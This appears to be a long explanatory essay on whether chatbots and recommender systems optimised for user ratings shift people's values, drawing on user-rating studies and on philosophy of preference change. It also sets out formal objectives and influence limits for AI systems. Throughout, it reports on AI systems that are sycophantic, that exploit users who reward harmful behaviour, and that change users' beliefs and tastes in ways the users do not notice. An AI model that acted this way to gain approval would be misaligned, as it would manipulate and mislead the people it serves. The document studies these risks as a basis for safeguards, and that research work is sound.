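
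Users gave well below average ratings where the researchers found signs of actual distortion in value judgements or actions, which is unsurprising because the researchers counted only cases where users expressed regret. Ratings were above average where users had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users never realised anything was wrong. A developer who trains on ratings can therefore expect users to penalise influence they regret, but not influence they fail to notice.

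Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also became more common in the rated data, particularly after May 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues can't separate the models' effect from changes in who gave ratings or how freely people discussed their problems.

The researchers also tested more directly whether optimisation pressure makes the problem worse. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Then they used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. Picking from larger sets did not substantially change the share of selected answers that took over the user's judgement.

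This counts against the idea that optimising for approval must push chatbots towards such answers. But Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it may favour different answers from the raw user ratings that OpenAI added in 2025. The test also measured what the chatbot wrote, not how its answers affected people.

The claim that optimising for satisfaction changes users' values therefore has much less support than the other two. Simulations show that training can produce chatbots that exploit users who reward harmful behaviour, and OpenAI's update suggests that user ratings can help make a real chatbot more sycophantic. Neither tracked whether real people's values changed. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users before release, which could have been a starting point for studying this, but the company measured how they used and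 rated the chatbot, not what happened to their own judgement.

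## Which changes in what people value are objectionable

If a randomised trial found that a year of talking to a chatbot had changed people's values, this wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong, because school, friendship and age change people's values too. In a review of the psychology, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes adolescents as especially drawn to novelty and social approval, while older people tend to put more weight on close relationships. People who emigrate often move towards the values of their new country.

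Anyone who objects to a change in what someone values needs a standard that explains what is wrong with it. One option is to ask whether the person approves of the change, but then we have to decide when to ask. Other standards are based on how the change came about, or on whether it was good for the person.

### Approval before the change

If we judge a change by asking people beforehand, we can condemn turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the original Bob objects. We can also make sense of people who choose to restrict their own later choices. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If she asks for fast food after a bad day at work, she may well want the assistant to follow her earlier instruction.

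But she might ask five years later, when she has recovered and decided that she was too strict with herself. Relying on her earlier approval would then put the judgment she made as a frightened patient above the one she makes now that she is healthy.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers a man who, when he was young, wanted above all to be a poet. His wish didn't depend on his continuing to have it. Now he has no desire to write poems, and most of us would say that his old wish gives him no reason to. Yet many of us think he should save for his old age because of what he will want then, even if he doesn't care about it now. We must either count his past desires as well as his future ones or find a reason to discount only the past ones.

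Past wishes seem to carry more weight when they express an ideal. Parfit also describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and asks her to promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. Many people feel she should keep her promise to the young man, but probably partly because they admire his ideals. If he had arranged to disinherit any child who married a foreigner, and had since become more tolerant, few people would want her to hold him to it.

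### Approval after the change

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea that governments should "nudge" people towards better choices. According to *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023), they consider a nudge legitimate if the person would later assent to it, given time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and freedom from bias. This test works well for someone who wants to stay on the sofa on a cold evening but will be glad if she goes for a run.

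Judging a nudge by whether the person later approves of it works badly when the nudge produces the approval. Pettigrew imagines someone who values a child-free life for the time it leaves for friends and volunteering. The government nudges this person into adopting a child, they form a strong bond, and the new parent is sincerely glad. The nudge passes the test, but it seems wrong. Removing biases from the parent's judgment doesn't solve the problem, because loving one's child isn't a bias.

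Pettigrew adapts a starker case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will probably come to love that child so much that she wouldn't swap them for the healthy child she could have had. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but that future gladness is a bad reason to conceive now.

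Sunstein accepts part of this problem. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes him as saying that some people have no preference until a nudge gives them one, that a nudge can also change an existing preference, and that people may end up grateful either way. Hausman's *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* objects to correcting people's choices to match their own "purified" preferences, because behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of options to purify.

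### Approval at both times

A natural fix is to require that the person approve of the change both before and after it. This rules out the adoption nudge, because the child-free person would have refused it. But it also lets the earlier self veto good changes. A boy who hates his reading lessons, and would still hate them however long he thought about it, may grow up to love books.

The double test can also be too permissive if a system changes a viewer's tastes in small steps. She might approve of each change both before and after it, yet end up as someone she would originally have been horrified to become. To prevent this, we would have to ask her at the start whether she approves of the whole series of changes, which would give her back the veto.

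Pettigrew's own theory is that someone whose values will change should choose by taking a weighted average of the judgements of their different selves. Suppose the child-free person scores a child-free life 8 and parenthood 5, but would score parenthood 9 as a parent. Remaining child-free gets 8 from both the present and the future self. Adopting gets 5 from the present self and 9 from the future one, so it has the higher average only if the present self has less than a quarter of the weight.

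This avoids an absolute veto, but somebody has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reassesses the weights at each decision could make inconsistent plans. The method also assumes that a parent's score of 9 and a child-free person's score of 8 are on the same scale.

### Wanting to want something

People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that only meta-preferences can distinguish welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. He would welcome a recommender giving him a taste for mushrooms, although he doesn't want to eat any now.

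Ashton and Franklin point out that people also care about what causes their preferences to change. Someone might be happy to become more conservative from reading history but not from using a feed that kept making her angry. They suggest that a recommender that could predict such effects should get users' consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see.

Meta-preferences can themselves be the problem. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. A system that followed her meta-preference would help remove the one desire that seems to be her own. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender might first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences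 with their consent.

### Changes that nobody can judge in advance

Asking for consent also assumes that people know what they are agreeing to. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some of life's largest choices they can't. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have accepted and love their new lives, but they say you can't understand what it is like until you try. The experience would teach you something you can't learn any other way and change what you care about most. So you can't choose by imagining how good each life would be for you, because you can't imagine life as a vampire and would judge it by different standards once you were living it.

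Paul thinks having a first child is like this for many people. She suggests they can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. This is a reason to respect a person's decision to take such a step, but not to let a company or government make that decision for her.

Agnes Callard (2018), in *Aspiration*, thinks that people can change their values rationally if they do so gradually, although Carroll and colleagues mention her alongside Paul as someone who denies that decisions to change oneself can have a rational basis. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who can't yet hear what is so good about a symphony. The student may promise herself chocolate for sitting through it, but her main reason for listening is a dim idea that the music is worth loving, and she is working to understand why. Her present values can't fully justify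 the effort, but she expects to have a better reason later.

This explains what the approval tests miss in ordinary education. The student is working toward new preferences, rather than acting on her old ones or waiting for new ones to happen to her. She notices whether she is hearing more, and she can give up. A recommender could support her by suggesting harder pieces when she asks for them. But the boy who hates reading isn't aspiring to anything, so aspiration isn't necessary for a change to be acceptable. It isn't sufficient either, because people can work just as patiently at becoming good members of a cult.

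### Sour grapes and hidden influence

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes*, first published in 1982, uses the story to argue against a form of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm if he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so we can hardly use his indifference to justify keeping them from him. Philosophers call a desire that has adjusted in this way an adaptive preference. For example, a girl who lives where no girl can go to school may have an adaptive preference if she says she doesn't want to go.

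Adjusting one's desires isn't always a mistake. A Stoic might deliberately train himself to want only what he can get, which Elster calls character planning and doesn't condemn. Colburn examines three ways Elster tries to distinguish the Stoic from the fox. The first is that the fox's change is purely causal, but the Stoic's change has causes too. The second is that the change happens behind the fox's back, but people get hungry without deciding to, and this doesn't make them less autonomous. The third is that drives shape the fox's preferences while meta-preferences shape the Stoic's, but Friedman's example of the obedient wife gives good reason to doubt that meta-preferences make the difference.

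Colburn argues that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he admitted that he thought so only because they were out of reach. A hungry person, by contrast, can learn why she is hungry and still want to eat. This suggests testing a preference by telling the person how it came about and seeing whether it survives. If a viewer's love of serials fades when she learns that the service promoted them because they keep people watching, we have some reason to think the influence was objectionable.

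The test works well for deception, but some bad influences aren't hidden. Ashton and Franklin think that people can be manipulated even when they know how it works. A gambler may understand exactly how a slot machine keeps her playing and still crave it. She can't act on what she knows, so we might also require that people be able to revise the new preference. But that requirement may be too strict, because parents can't easily stop loving their children and few of them would call this a defect.

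Bypassing reflection is not always wrong either. Aristotle thought moral education should shape desires through habit, and parents still teach children to share before the children can weigh the reasons. This seems acceptable partly because the children can examine the habit when they are older, and partly because sharing is a good habit.

### The person's good, whatever they prefer

We could therefore judge a change by whether it is good for the person. This test gives the simplest explanation of what is wrong when deprived people learn to expect very little, even if they do so openly and approve of it throughout. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health programmes already treat the preferences behind smoking as something to change, and that feminist scholars refuse to take preferences at face value when inequality has shaped them.

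But influence can be illegitimate even when its result is good. Nudging the child-free person into parenthood without their agreement would be objectionable even if the government was right that they would have a better life as a parent. People also disagree about what a good life is, and Nguyen argues that values need tailoring to the individual, which gives us a reason to doubt that an outsider will judge correctly.

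So none of these standards works alone, but they are useful together. Bob's conversion is easy to judge because he objected beforehand and it relies on false beliefs. His approval afterwards does little to outweigh this. The music student's case is easy too, since she wants the change, works at it openly and can stop. Cases are hard when the standards conflict, and then we have to decide which matters most.

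### Eight objectives for people who change

A friend can make that decision case by case, but a system that maximises a score needs a formula. Carroll and colleagues compare eight formulas in several toy examples. In one example, the "writer's curse", Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. The table shows the system's best strategy in his case and in the original Bob's, assuming the system plans at least three steps ahead unless the formula forbids it.

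| Objective | Whose scores count | Derek | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self at each step | Leaves him alone | Converts him |
| Final | The self at the end | Makes him a poet until the last step | Converts him |
| Initial | The self at the start | Makes him a poet | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | The self he would have been without the system | Makes him a poet | Leaves him alone |
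| Myopic | The present self, for the next step only | Makes him a poet | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | The self at each step, but his preferences must develop as they would have anyway | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | One self that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

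The initial objective corresponds to approval beforehand, so Derek's later misery doesn't count. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result because Derek would have stayed ambitious if the system had left him alone. It can also favour clickbait, because it still uses the preferences of a user who would never have become disillusioned. The myopic objective covers only the next step, when Derek still wants the push.

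The final objective corresponds to approval afterwards. Under it, the assistant keeps Derek writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. His old ambition returns, and he looks back with admiration on years that he hated at the time. Carroll and colleagues think standard chatbot training, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, resembles this objective.

Optimising the real-time objective leaves Derek unchanged, because it counts the low scores he would give as an unhappy poet. But it converts Bob, because his later selves give high scores. The privileged objective could produce good results in both cases, for example by using the judgements Derek and Bob would make if fully informed. But nobody knows what those judgements are, and the result depends on which self is chosen.

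The two remaining objectives protect both men. The constrained objective rules out any change in how their preferences develop. ParetoUD requires every self a person could become to rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. (If several strategies pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without worsening it for another.) Although the ambitious Derek prefers the push, the unhappy poet prefers inaction, so only inaction passes.

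The drawback of this protection is that the system often does nothing. Diana, the tired woman with the AI personal trainer, has the same scores as Bob, so any formula that uses only those scores must treat them alike. A designer who wants to nudge Diana but not Bob needs other information, such as whether the influence relies on false beliefs.

ParetoUD sometimes favours acting, but an example in the paper's appendix suggests that agreement among a person's selves isn't always enough to make a change in values acceptable. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so the system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD permits this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank more. But he originally scored his situation at −1, and the anxious Charlie scores his at −5.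 Each self compares the two amounts of water by its own standard, so none of them counts the added anxiety against the change.

Carroll and colleagues made up these examples to show that each objective can fail, so the examples aren't evidence of how often it would. The verdicts are also open to dispute, since someone who thinks great poetry is worth an unhappy life might want the assistant to push Derek. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a general theory of what to do when preferences change.

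### Limits on how much a system may change people

If no formula can identify good changes, designers could instead limit how much a system changes people. Carroll and colleagues used such a limit in their 2022 simulations of recommenders. They penalised the recommender for leaving a trust region around two cases they considered safe, one in which a user's preferences stayed as they started and one in which they underwent only the "natural" changes that would happen without the recommender's influence.

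They measured the distance by comparing how much a user enjoys the items with how much she would have enjoyed them if her preferences had changed only in the safe way. If a viewer now gives a serial a 9 but would have given it a 4 with her natural tastes, the serial adds 5 to the distance. If she would enjoy everything she watches just as much with either set of tastes, the distance is zero, however much the rest of her tastes have changed.

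The penalty also applies to welcome changes. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they don't expect any list of safe changes to be complete. Ashton and Franklin object that some users like how a recommender changes their tastes, and that causal analysis alone can't identify those users.

Kanwal and Tran propose a budget for how far a system may shift a person's preferences. At each step, designers compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline. The difference must stay below a cap at every step, and the sum of the differences over the whole period must stay within an overall limit.

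Under this formula, a small lasting change can use more of the budget than a large temporary one. Suppose a viewer's liking for documentaries would have stayed at 7 out of 10, but the service lowers it to 6.5 in the first week and keeps it there. This uses 0.5 of the budget every week, or 26 over a year. A drop to 3 for five weeks, followed by a full recovery, uses only 20. A budget of 25 would therefore allow the temporary drop but forbid the lasting one, even if the viewer welcomed the lasting change.

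Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only how far the person is from the baseline. With a cap of 1, a service could move her by 0.9 in one week but not by 1.1 over ten years. To limit speed, designers would have to cap how much the difference grows from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages, so the measured influence could be zero for a system that was equally likely to push her hard to the left or hard to the right.

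The budget is one of five constraints, and some of the others make up for its weaknesses. One bars a system from increasing the factual errors that shape people's preferences, which would protect Bob. Another requires the person to endorse the whole process at the end, but Bob would do so once converted. A third limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values, but Friedman's obedient wife could satisfy it by learning to love washing dishes. Kanwal and Tran leave the measures and thresholds open and haven't tested the scheme on people or in simulation.

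### Choosing the baseline

Both proposals depend on knowing how a person would have changed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues would like to know how users' preferences would develop if they had access to all content and could take it all in. Nobody can observe this, so they used random recommendations instead. These aren't neutral, because if most of a video service's catalogue is crime serials, a random selection will mostly show people crime serials.

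Researchers who study social media often use a chronological feed as the baseline. Such a feed is easy to build, but it shows more posts from accounts that post a lot, and people may already follow accounts that an algorithm recommended. Other researchers compare users with people who have left the platform. This comparison captures more of the platform's influence, but it also includes the effects of whatever people do with the extra time. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparison with a human tutor, though one would expect a tutor to change a pupil's preferences too.

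The choice of what counts as inaction can change which system counts as influencing people. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranked posts by users' votes would probably show news. They admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a system that showed news would count as influencing people and could violate a strict limit on influence.

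Even with an agreed baseline, nobody can observe both versions of the same person. A randomised trial can estimate the average difference between two groups, but not how one viewer would have turned out under the baseline. The service may also change people in the comparison group through friends who use it.

Limiting change from a baseline can also preserve a bad starting point. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this is the wrong policy when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. For example, a smoker who would have gone on smoking needs a system that moves her away from the baseline. But exempting such cases requires judging which preferences are harmful, which the limit on influence was supposed to avoid.

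Designers can hedge by using more than one baseline, as Carroll and colleagues did when they combined starting preferences with natural changes. It also matters who chooses the baseline. A company could choose to compare each new version of its feed with the previous one, and its users' preferences could then move a long way over ten years without any single update exceeding the limit on preference change.
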